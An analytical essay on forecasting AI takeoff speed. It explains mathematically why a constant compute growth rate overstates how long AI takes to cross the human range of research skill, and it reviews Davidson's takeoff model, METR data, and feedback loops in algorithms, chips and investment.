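# Why a constant compute growth rate understates crossing speed in AI research skill

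## The constant-growth estimate of a crossing time

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate how long AI systems will take to get from the level of a weak human worker in some field to the level of the best. A common method is to divide the increase in training compute that the better system needs by the yearly growth rate of training compute. The estimate holds as long as that rate stays constant. That condition is doubtful for AI research, meaning the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, because an AI system that can do some of this work helps to produce the growth in compute.

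### Effective compute

Training a modern AI system means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. That number is the physical training compute. It does not settle how capable the system will be, since better methods get more out of each operation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore multiplies the two:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

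In Davidson's example, one operation with the methods of 2025 might be worth ten with the methods of 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the second factor, A, as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires, so A doubles when the requirement halves. Its simple yardstick is the time needed to train a language model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

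The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because A includes everything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Cleaner and better-chosen training data count too, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the measured gain.

Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow by multiplication, so orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are a convenient unit for their growth. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, a threefold increase is about 0.48, and a fivefold increase is about 0.70. Effective compute is the product of the two factors, so its yearly growth rate g, in orders of magnitude, is the sum of their yearly growth rates.

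### The division

The human range in AI research is the span of skill from a weak working AI researcher to the best one. Its width, W, is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute that separate an AI system at the bottom from an AI system at the top. If g0 is the growth rate at the moment when AI enters the range, and the rate never changes, the crossing time is

T = W / g0

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that W is 4, so the system at the top needs ten thousand times the effective compute of the system at the bottom. Suppose also that g0 is one order of magnitude a year, split evenly between physical compute and algorithms, so that each grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The constant-growth estimate is then four years, over which physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise a hundredfold. The example separates the two because AI help may reach them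 at different times and with different force.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives current growth rates for compute. The training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress from several research groups. These are a factor of 3 a year for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and 3.5 or 10 a year for the whole training process. One group's estimates for pretraining are lower, at 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. The table applies some of these rates to a width of four orders of magnitude.

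| Growth of physical compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Sum, in orders of magnitude a year | Constant-growth estimate for W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times a year (illustrative case) | 3.2 times a year (illustrative case) | 1.00 | 4.0 years |
| 2.5 times a year (chip sales) | 3 times a year | 0.88 | 4.6 years |
| 5 times a year (frontier training) | 3 times a year | 1.18 | 3.4 years |
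| 5 times a year (frontier training) | 10 times a year | 1.70 | 2.4 years |

The third row agrees with *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which estimates overall progress at about 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. So the illustrative rate is a little slow by current standards.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the largest runs take a rising share of all chips, and that share has a ceiling. Davidson allowed for this in 2023. Without any help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once the share could rise no further. He averaged this to 0.5 and divided a width of 4 orders of magnitude by it to get a crossing time of eight years, which he then shortened by simulating AI's own contribution to research. Even a "constant"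 rate may therefore be the average of a falling one. His average has since turned out too low. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that both compute and algorithms have advanced faster than he expected.

The algorithmic figures are less certain. To estimate them, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models, and developers often keep the training compute secret. Benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, also become too easy after a few years, so each provides only a short record. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that interval alone means that crossing four orders of magnitude could take anywhere from 1.7 to 4 years.

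The two factors may also not be separate, because some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment that the same essay reports, the advantage of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) over an older design was 6.3-fold at a small scale of training and 26-fold at a scale thirty times larger. With such improvements, part of the measured growth in A is a by-product of growth in physical compute, and would stop if physical compute stopped growing. Adding the two rates still describes the past correctly, but it is less reliable for predicting a future in which one of them speeds up and the other does not.

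### How wide is the human range?

W is harder to estimate than g0. The figure of 4 comes from Davidson, who estimated the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes the estimate as a probability distribution between 1 and 9 orders of magnitude, densest around 4. At one order of magnitude a year, the constant-growth estimate could be anything from one year to nine.

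The spread is so large because the evidence is indirect and conflicting. Davidson's median guess was that, with 2020 methods, training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations. He judged that 10^27 would not be enough for 20% of the tasks, so the gap is at most nine orders of magnitude. The history of language models suggests a gap of about five orders. GPT-3 took some 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson supposed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap. Comparing brain sizes suggests about two orders. By extrapolation from the weak relation between brain size and IQ, a brain ten times larger would gain some 120 IQ points, which seems ample, and a model ten times larger needs perhaps a hundred times the training compute. Davidson calls that extrapolation heroic. The gap would exceed five orders if the hardest tasks required training on problems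 that take a month each and the easy ones needed only problems that take seconds.

Even a precise value for this gap would be only a proxy for the human range in research, because the two start and end at different levels of ability. An AI system that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks may be well below a weak AI researcher, or above one, depending on which tasks it does. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the general economy, and gives the example of a system that has automated 20% of economic tasks and 40% of research tasks. His standard for the upper end is a human professional, whereas the human range ends at the best researcher alive. The mismatch at the lower end could make the gap too wide or too narrow as a measure of W, and the mismatch at the upper end makes it too narrow.

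Redwood Research offers a more direct estimate, based on how much human researchers differ from one another, measured in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84% of people. In a field of two million, Redwood places the median employee of an AI company 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the few best researchers 4.5 above it. It also estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute raises an AI system by about 1.2 standard deviations. The gap of 3 standard deviations between the median employee and the best researchers therefore has a width of 3 / 1.2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. However, a weak researcher is some way below the median employee of a leading company. Starting from the median of the whole field gives 4.5 / 1.2, or about 3.8 orders of magnitude.

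That is close to 4, but the agreement is weak evidence. The figure of 1.2 is based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were about one standard deviation apart, and exams are a poor proxy for research. The same essay derives 2 to 6 standard deviations per order from brain size, which would reduce the distance from the median employee to the best to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders.

Research skill also has more than one component. The AI Futures Project separates coding from what it calls research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from their results. It places the top of the range at AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. A system may pass the best human at coding while its taste is still mediocre, and a single number W doesn't capture that difference. This simplification is fair for estimating how long the whole crossing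 takes, but less so for estimating how much help a system halfway across can give.

It will also be hard to infer the width of the human range afterwards from how long the crossing took. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which AI goes from the level of the median employee to full automation of AI research during 2027, while overall progress runs three times as fast as on the earlier trend. The crossing takes one year but covers three years of ordinary progress, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. Anyone who multiplied that one year by the old growth rate would get 1.2 orders of magnitude and wrongly conclude that the crossing was short because the human range is narrow, rather than because progress had sped up.

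### Why research is unlike chess

For chess, a forecaster who knew the width of the human range and the average growth rate could have found the crossing time by dividing the width by the rate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces the crossing from a program of about beginner strength in 1957 to one rated above the best human in 2006, though it cautions that sources for the early ratings are poor. Over those roughly 49 years, people built faster chips and wrote better chess programs, and a master-strength program was no more useful for either task than a beginner-strength one. The growth rate may have varied for other reasons, but it did not depend on how far across the range the programs had come.

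Translation is nearly as simple. A system that translates well does not design chips or training methods, but it does earn money, which buys chips, so compute growth depends slightly on translation skill. Cunningham and colleagues treat this route through revenue and investment as a separate feedback loop, and expect such economic loops to be slower than the loop through research.

In AI research, W measures skill at raising A and, to some extent, at designing better chips. As AI systems climb this range, they get better at the work that moves them up it, so g depends directly on how much of W they have already crossed.

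The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965 he observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any human at such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. The argument about crossing times does not require Good's ultraintelligent machine, since a system partway up the human range may already do enough of the research to change its pace.

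Whether the pace does change, and by enough to matter, depends on three premises.

1. AI help raises research output. The output in question is that of the whole research effort, which may rise by much less than the speed of any one task that AI takes over. Only additional help counts, because whatever AI already contributes when it enters the range is part of g0.
2. Higher research output raises the growth rate of effective compute. In the four-year example this is most plausible for the algorithmic half. The physical half depends on factories, power and money as well as on ideas.
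3. Nothing cancels the gain. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" on this ground: improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the research may run short of something that AI labour cannot replace, such as compute for experiments.

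## What happens to the estimate when the growth rate rises on the way

Suppose for now that all three premises hold, so the growth rate g rises as AI systems move up the human range. The starting rate g0 is then correct only at the bottom of the range, and dividing the whole width W by g0 overestimates the crossing time. A better calculation lets the rate vary across the range.

### From a division to an integral

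Let x be the distance that AI has already covered, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so that x runs from 0 at the bottom of the range to W at the top. Let g(x) be the growth rate at that point. A very short stretch of length dx takes dx / g(x) years, and the crossing time is the sum over all the stretches:

T = ∫ dx / g(x), from x = 0 to x = W

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also finds the time AI takes to reach a given level of capability by adding up the time for each small gain.

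If g(x) equals g0 throughout, the integral reduces to W / g0. If g(x) never falls below g0 and exceeds it on part of the range, that part takes less time than it would at g0 and the rest takes no longer, so T is less than W / g0. The size of the difference depends on how g(x) rises.

### When all growth speeds up

In the simplest case, g rises by the same percentage with each order of magnitude and ends at m times g0:

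g(x) = g0 × m^(x/W)

Writing u for x / W, the share of the range already covered, turns the integral into

T = (W / g0) × ∫ m^(−u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The remaining integral equals (1 − 1/m) / ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm, so

T = (W / g0) × (1 − 1/m) / ln m

In the illustrative case, the crossing takes four years at a constant growth rate (W = 4, g0 = 1), but only 2.9 years if the growth rate doubles by the top of the range (m = 2) and 1.6 years if it rises tenfold (m = 10).

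A tenfold rise in the rate thus shortens the crossing by a factor of only about 2.6. AI spends much more time on the slow early stretches than on the fast late ones, so using the midpoint between the first and last rates, 5.5 orders of magnitude a year, gives a crossing time that is too short, about 0.7 years. For the same reason, a driver who covers half a route at 30 kilometres an hour and the other half at 60 averages 40, not 45.

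The exponential form follows from a standard model of automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes full automation and sets the growth rate of software quality, its counterpart to algorithmic efficiency, proportional to a fixed power of software quality itself. The rate then rises by the same percentage with every order of magnitude. The exponent depends on how strongly progress responds to research effort and how quickly improvements get harder to find. With an exponent of 0.39, the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. Each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, so nine doublings take as long as 3.9 would at the initial pace. A tenfold rise over four orders of magnitude is more gradual, as it should be for a range in which people still do part of the research.

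### When only algorithms speed up

AI help may raise the growth of algorithmic efficiency long before it raises the growth of physical compute. Suppose that physical compute keeps growing at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while the algorithmic rate starts at 0.5 and rises tenfold by the top of the range:

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(x/4)

The integral then gives a crossing time of 2.1 years. That is still about half the constant-growth estimate, but half a year longer than if all growth had risen tenfold. The table compares the two cases for other final rates, including one below the starting rate.

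| Rate at the top, relative to the rate at entry | Crossing time if all growth changes | Crossing time if only algorithmic growth changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 5.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 (no change) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2 times | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 times | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |

Physical compute growth does not speed up, which limits the gain in two ways. First, when the algorithmic growth rate has risen tenfold, the total growth rate is only 5.5 times what it was at entry. Second, algorithms have to cover more of the distance. In a four-year crossing, physical compute grows a hundredfold and supplies two of the four orders of magnitude. In a 2.1-year crossing, it grows only elevenfold and supplies about one, so human and AI researchers have to improve algorithmic efficiency about 900-fold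 instead of a hundredfold. If such improvements get harder to find, a fast crossing requires finding harder ones than a slow crossing does.

### Most of the gain comes late

In this mixed case, the first two orders of magnitude take about 1.45 years and the last two about 0.6. Individually, the four take roughly 10, 7, 5 and 3 months. At a constant growth rate, each half of the range would take two years, so the acceleration saves a little over half a year in the lower half and nearly 1.4 years in the upper half.

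A forecaster who checked halfway would therefore see only a modest effect. The average growth rate so far would be about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would put the second half at another 1.45 years, more than twice the true figure. Even the exact rate at that moment, 2.1 orders of magnitude a year, would give an estimate of almost a full year. Updating the constant-growth estimate with new data reduces the error but does not remove it as long as the rate keeps rising.

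An extreme case shows how little a very high final speed can shorten the crossing. A footnote in Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes a toy model in which speed is inversely proportional to the distance still to go. AI moves twice as fast at the halfway point as at the start, ten times as fast with a tenth of the distance left, and infinitely fast at the end. Yet the whole crossing still takes half as long as it would at the starting speed, because hardly any distance is left by the time the speed is enormous.

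The crossing time therefore depends heavily on how much AI systems help research while they are still mediocre at it. If they don't speed up progress over the first two orders of magnitude, the crossing in the example takes at least two years, however much they help afterwards. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's current model, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. It attributes a significant part of the change to lower expectations of how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

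Delays push the gain later still. The integral makes g depend only on x, which assumes that each improvement speeds up work on the next one immediately. Ord points out that real feedback loops run in steps, some of which may last months or years, because a developer has to finish a better system before it can help with research. If the developers in the mixed case start using a new system only after each full order of magnitude, the algorithmic rate rises in four steps rather than smoothly, and the crossing takes 2.5 years instead of 2.1.

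### Which growth rate to start from

The baseline for the claim that constant growth understates crossing speed is g0, the growth rate at entry. This can differ greatly from the growth rate in a world without AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long it would take to cross one part of the range. That part starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. It ends with an AI system that matches the best human researcher at the whole job. If humans alone did the research, with fixed hardware, their median guess is four years, setting aside a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already matches that researcher. They also guess that the coder makes algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without AI, and that the later system makes it 25 times as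 fast. They let the speed-up rise exponentially from five to 25.

A constant speed-up of five would cut four years to 0.8. If the speed-up instead rises from 5 to 25, then m = 5, and by the formula the time roughly halves again, to 0.4 years. (The published median is 0.3, partly because of that 15% chance.) The crossing is therefore ten times faster than with humans alone, but a factor of five comes from help the coder already gives at the start. A forecaster who measured g0 at that point would have included that help, and would be wrong only by the remaining factor of two.

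Readers can fall into the same confusion with Davidson's toy model. His range starts when AI can do 20% of tasks, so he compares the last 80% of the distance with and without automation and finds a ratio of 2.5. But AI help has already raised the speed by a quarter at the start of that range. The ratio is 2 when measured against the speed at that point.

Mixing the two baselines counts some of AI's help twice. Suppose AI has already doubled the pace of total progress when it enters the range, so the measured g0 of one order of magnitude a year would have been 0.5 without it. Suppose also that AI at the top of the range makes total progress ten times as fast as it would be without AI. The rate then rises from 1 to 5 during the crossing, so m is 5 and the crossing takes 2.0 years. Using m = 10 would give 1.6 years, because it would count the initial doubling again when g0 already includes it.

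That mistake is easy to make with recent data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents an 11-week study at the AI developer Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The previous pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

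These figures measure test performance and are only a rough guide to effective compute. Still, a g0 taken from late 2026 already includes much of the help that a g0 taken from 2024 and 2025 leaves out. In the four-year example, doubling g0 alone would cut the estimate to two years. Either starting date is acceptable if the rest of the calculation matches it. With the later rate, m must include only the further rise from that date, and W only the remaining distance. Combining the new rate with the old width would shorten the estimate twice over, since AI has already covered part of the distance.

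Not every rise in the growth rate comes from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Lorica notes that METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025. A new method such as step-by-step reasoning may raise g for only a year or two. If a forecaster attributes the whole rise to feedback and projects it forward, m will be too high.

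### Why the rate need not rise

The growth rate would not stay constant without feedback, either. Past growth relied on developers hiring more researchers and buying more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same.

In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. He expects cumulative spending to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognise the potential of AI, which makes algorithmic efficiency grow by about 31% a year. (Both rates are continuously compounded.) If annual spending stopped rising, cumulative spending would take four years to double, and by then algorithmic efficiency would be growing at only about 16% a year.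 To keep growth at 31% for those four years, research input would have to rise 2.7-fold, whether it came from people or from AI. If human input stayed flat and AI supplied that whole increase, the feedback would be substantial, but the constant-growth estimate would still be about right.

The apparent size of the effect depends on the path it is compared with. Davidson's constant-growth estimate for the crossing was eight years. When he modelled human investment in more detail, still leaving out AI help, the crossing took about 12 years, and adding AI help cut that to about five. AI therefore speeds up the crossing by a factor of about 2.4 relative to the detailed path without it, but by only 1.6 relative to the constant-growth estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland faced a related problem in defining their speed-up, because if they compared a project with its own remaining staff, a company could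 raise its speed-up by dismissing people, even if its AI stayed the same. They therefore compare the project with a human workforce that keeps growing on the historical trend.

Whether g rises is an empirical question. At any point, g is the rate that people alone would achieve there, multiplied by AI's speed-up of total progress. The human-only rate tends to fall as improvements get harder to find, unless developers keep adding people and compute. When it falls, g rises only if the speed-up grows faster than the human-only rate declines. Suppose the speed-up goes from 2 to 3 during the crossing while the human-only rate halves. Growth then ends at three quarters of its starting value, and the formula, which also works for m below 1, gives a crossing time of 4.6 years. The constant-growth estimate of four years is too short in this case, even though AI helps more at the top of the range than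 at the bottom.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether, with human labour and compute held fixed, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly absolute gain in efficiency by more than 1%. If it does, the growth rate rises by itself. If the gain rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls. For current systems, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Growth would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they see evidence that this figure has been increasing.

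On that estimate, the feedback would fade if staff and compute stopped growing. But they are still growing, and even weak feedback adds to what they contribute, so the crossing can take less time than W / g0 without the feedback passing the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback in a similar model. Progress can be rapid while the effect of each improvement weakens from one development cycle to the next. The feedback can also become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, so a steady growth rate at entry is poor evidence that the rate will stay steady.

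The parameters that determine the sign also strongly affect forecasts of when AI will take over research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies each parameter of a small model in turn. Two of them delay the automation of AI research far more than the others: how steeply the returns to software research diminish, and how slowly automation advances as effective compute grows.

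## How AI help raises the growth of algorithms and of compute

The calculations so far let g rise with the distance covered without specifying the cause. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computing power per dollar, and the developer's spending, so g is the sum of their growth rates. AI can raise algorithmic efficiency by doing research on training methods and data. It can also help design better chips, and it can earn money or attract investors. Extra money buys extra compute only if factories make more chips, so chip production is a fourth channel through which AI can raise g. In a crossing of a few years, a channel matters only if the help reaches a training run before the crossing is over.

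### The Full Takeoff Model

In 2023, Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model, the first detailed simulation of these channels working together. At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, and from that the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate. It then divides people, money and computing power among software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. The output of these three areas determines the effective compute at the next step.

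The main inputs are the training requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task, the gap of four orders of magnitude between that requirement and the one for AI that can do 20% of those tasks, and the returns to research. Davidson estimated from past spending that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, four times the corresponding figure for software.

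In Davidson's model, human investment grows faster after what he calls "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors grasp its potential. Investment in hardware research then grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%. Each year, developers also triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, until that share reaches a ceiling. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the Astral Codex Ten essay on the model, points out that such a surge was still speculation when Davidson released the draft in January 2023.

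AI raises research output in two ways as it takes over tasks. If it automates half of them, the same researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI may also do far more of its own half than people did. Davidson's best guess is that this can raise output by up to another factor of four before the unautomated tasks limit further gains. These gains multiply with those from human investment, so if each doubles research input, the total quadruples. Labour alone can't raise output without limit, because hardware research also needs equipment and software research needs compute for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware progress about a hundredfold.

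The effect is much smaller at the start. In a post on the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson expected that once AI can automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will already have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research and development, and will speed up progress there by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8.

The crossing times of about five years with AI automation and 12 without it come from runs with Davidson's best-guess inputs. When he ran the model 10,000 times with random inputs, the median crossing took 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded draws in which AI would already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some draws, research is also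 much easier to automate than other work, which shortens the median further.

The best-known figure, about three years, is for tasks in the general economy. In software and hardware research, the median time to go from 20% to 100% of tasks was 4.3 years, which is the closer comparison for a crossing of the human range in AI research. The research crossing takes longer because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it may already do most of the research.

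The model's median doubling times show how the acceleration builds up.

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Computing power per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Most of the change comes in the last two years before full automation. It is harder to believe that hardware keeps up with software almost until then. Davidson included a delay between hardware research and finished chips, but a year before full automation, the computing power a dollar buys still doubles in less than four months.

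### Criticisms of the model

Some of the inputs look dated. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency for the most general AI had been doubling every 2.5 years, or growing by a factor of 1.3 a year. He called this conservative because most measurements in specific fields already showed it doubling every one to two years. Even the lowest current estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect is higher, at a factor of 1.5 a year.

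Other objections concern what the model leaves out, such as the quality of training data. This concerned Kannegieter, whose *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives five arguments for later dates than Davidson's. In the discussion of that review, Kannegieter told Davidson that breakthroughs in AI-generated data would help, but the data would have to match the real world both in its individual examples and in their overall distribution. Davidson's report acknowledges the omission but doesn't settle its effect, since the crossing is slower if good data takes long to gather and faster if AI can produce it quickly.

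The hardware side drew criticism too. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, accepts abstract growth models as a tool for long-range forecasts but says they treat some of the most important parameters superficially.

In reply to other comments, Davidson conceded that the model has "a significant weakness" because it contains no account of why companies would invest. Spending follows preset growth rates before and after wake-up. Epoch AI later built a broader model, GATE, and the AI safety researcher Greenblatt judged in a review that it better represents how revenue from AI pays for chip factories. Davidson was less worried by the objection that people need time to change jobs after AI takes over their work. He expected this delay to slow the general economy more than AI research,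 where he doubted that AI would replace one whole job while leaving the others untouched.

The model also has a problem in how it ranks tasks by difficulty. A formula in its code ties the requirements for the easiest tasks to the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder and leaves 20% automation unchanged, the easiest tasks become easier and wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner. Learning only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected gives little reason to expect wake-up sooner, though one defence of the formula is that if tasks differ widely in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it as well.

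Davidson adjusted the results by hand for some of these omissions. He made the crossing about 30% longer in general, mostly to account for delays in deploying AI and gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year, mostly because of possible sudden jumps in capability. His final median crossing time for research tasks was five years.

### Algorithms and data: a delay of months

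*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) focuses more on delays. It divides AI's contribution into three feedback loops, for software, chip technology and chip production.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model. The developer uses these improvements to train a better system, which does the next round of research. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months for a new frontier model, so a two-year crossing has room for at most eight runs in a row. Improvements made after the main run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time, and developers could try some of them in a day. Epoch AI estimates that individual techniques of this kind improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

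This is also the work that AI companies can automate first. It happens entirely on computers, and the companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data to train AI on them.

Even so, AI help will reach some parts of training before others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training run with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both initially need the same amount of compute, cutting one's compute to almost nothing only halves the total. Other improvements soon reach a limit. For example, if the code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves half of the possible efficiency, perfect code would only double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in reducing the compute needed to run models, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures. Algorithmic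 growth may therefore come in spurts, each of which fades unless AI also learns to improve whatever has become the bottleneck.

Better data may bring both one-time and continuing gains. Improved filtering of pretraining text could be a one-time gain, but developers can more easily keep producing more of the exercises they use to train models after pretraining, and AI can help design them.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on growth in physical compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to exploit it. In that case, AI researchers could keep inventing better methods, but capability would stop rising once those methods needed more compute than was available. The real dependence is probably weaker, and developers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more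 compute every year. If compute became scarce, they could look for methods that need less.

### Chips: a delay of a year or more

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Factories can begin to print a new design within weeks, but it takes much longer to print enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. At that rate, printing as many new chips as already exist takes about a year. A developer can shorten the wait by putting a larger share of the new chips into its biggest training run. Better manufacturing processes take months longer because the chipmaker must first install them in its factories.

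The work is also harder to automate than software research. Experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge to their juniors inside a few specialised companies, so there is little data to train AI on. The tasks are more varied, and researchers have to test many ideas in physical experiments.

A shortage of ideas is less likely to be the obstacle. In Davidson's 2023 estimates, cumulative hardware research was growing by about 5% a year and computing power per dollar by about 28%. If AI multiplied yearly research effort by ten, cumulative research would grow ten times as fast and, with the same returns, computing power per dollar would rise twelvefold a year. That figure is far too high because the calculation leaves out duplicated work and the physical limits of chips, but it suggests that AI could improve chip designs much faster than factories could manufacture them.

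The chip production loop, in which AI and robots build and run the factories and supply the materials, is slower still. A new chip factory takes years to build, and full automation would require advanced robots, which have been relatively slow to develop. So the factories that supply chips for a two-year crossing must already exist or be under construction when it begins. AI could help sooner by getting more chips out of existing factories.

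Davidson and colleagues use the loops to define three kinds of intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress caused by AI improving AI. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at roughly 50% for the first, 75% for the second and 90% for the third, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The chance rises because each kind adds another loop. But the later kinds are likely to be more gradual, since they matter most if software alone proves too weak and progress depends on the slower loops.

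These probabilities apply once AI does all the work in the loops concerned, which for software is roughly when it finishes crossing the human range. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors, and growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. The result shows how strongly modest automation in several sectors can reinforce full automation in one. But these six years also come after the crossing, because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated.

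### Revenue and investment

Better AI can also increase compute without doing any research. Cunningham and colleagues describe economic loops in which capability raises output, part of the output pays for compute or data, and the added compute or data makes the next system more capable. More training compute raises capability directly, even if algorithms don't improve. Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers raises capability indirectly, by speeding up algorithmic progress.

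Output can mean an economy's GDP or one company's revenue. If it means GDP, the loop looks too slow to matter in a crossing that takes a few years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. A gain that small would pay for very little extra compute.

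The loop from AI company revenue to training compute is already running. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though some, such as Anthropic, depart markedly from that trend. A steady tripling helps pay for the growth in training compute that g0 already includes, so revenue raises g only if it grows faster than before. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, if chip prices stayed constant, the loop would keep accelerating on its own only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brought in about 15% more revenue.

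Companies don't have to wait for the revenue, because investors finance most of their spending. That can shorten the delay to the time it takes to raise money after an impressive new model. It also makes the channel less dependable, since investors can stop funding companies as quickly as they started.

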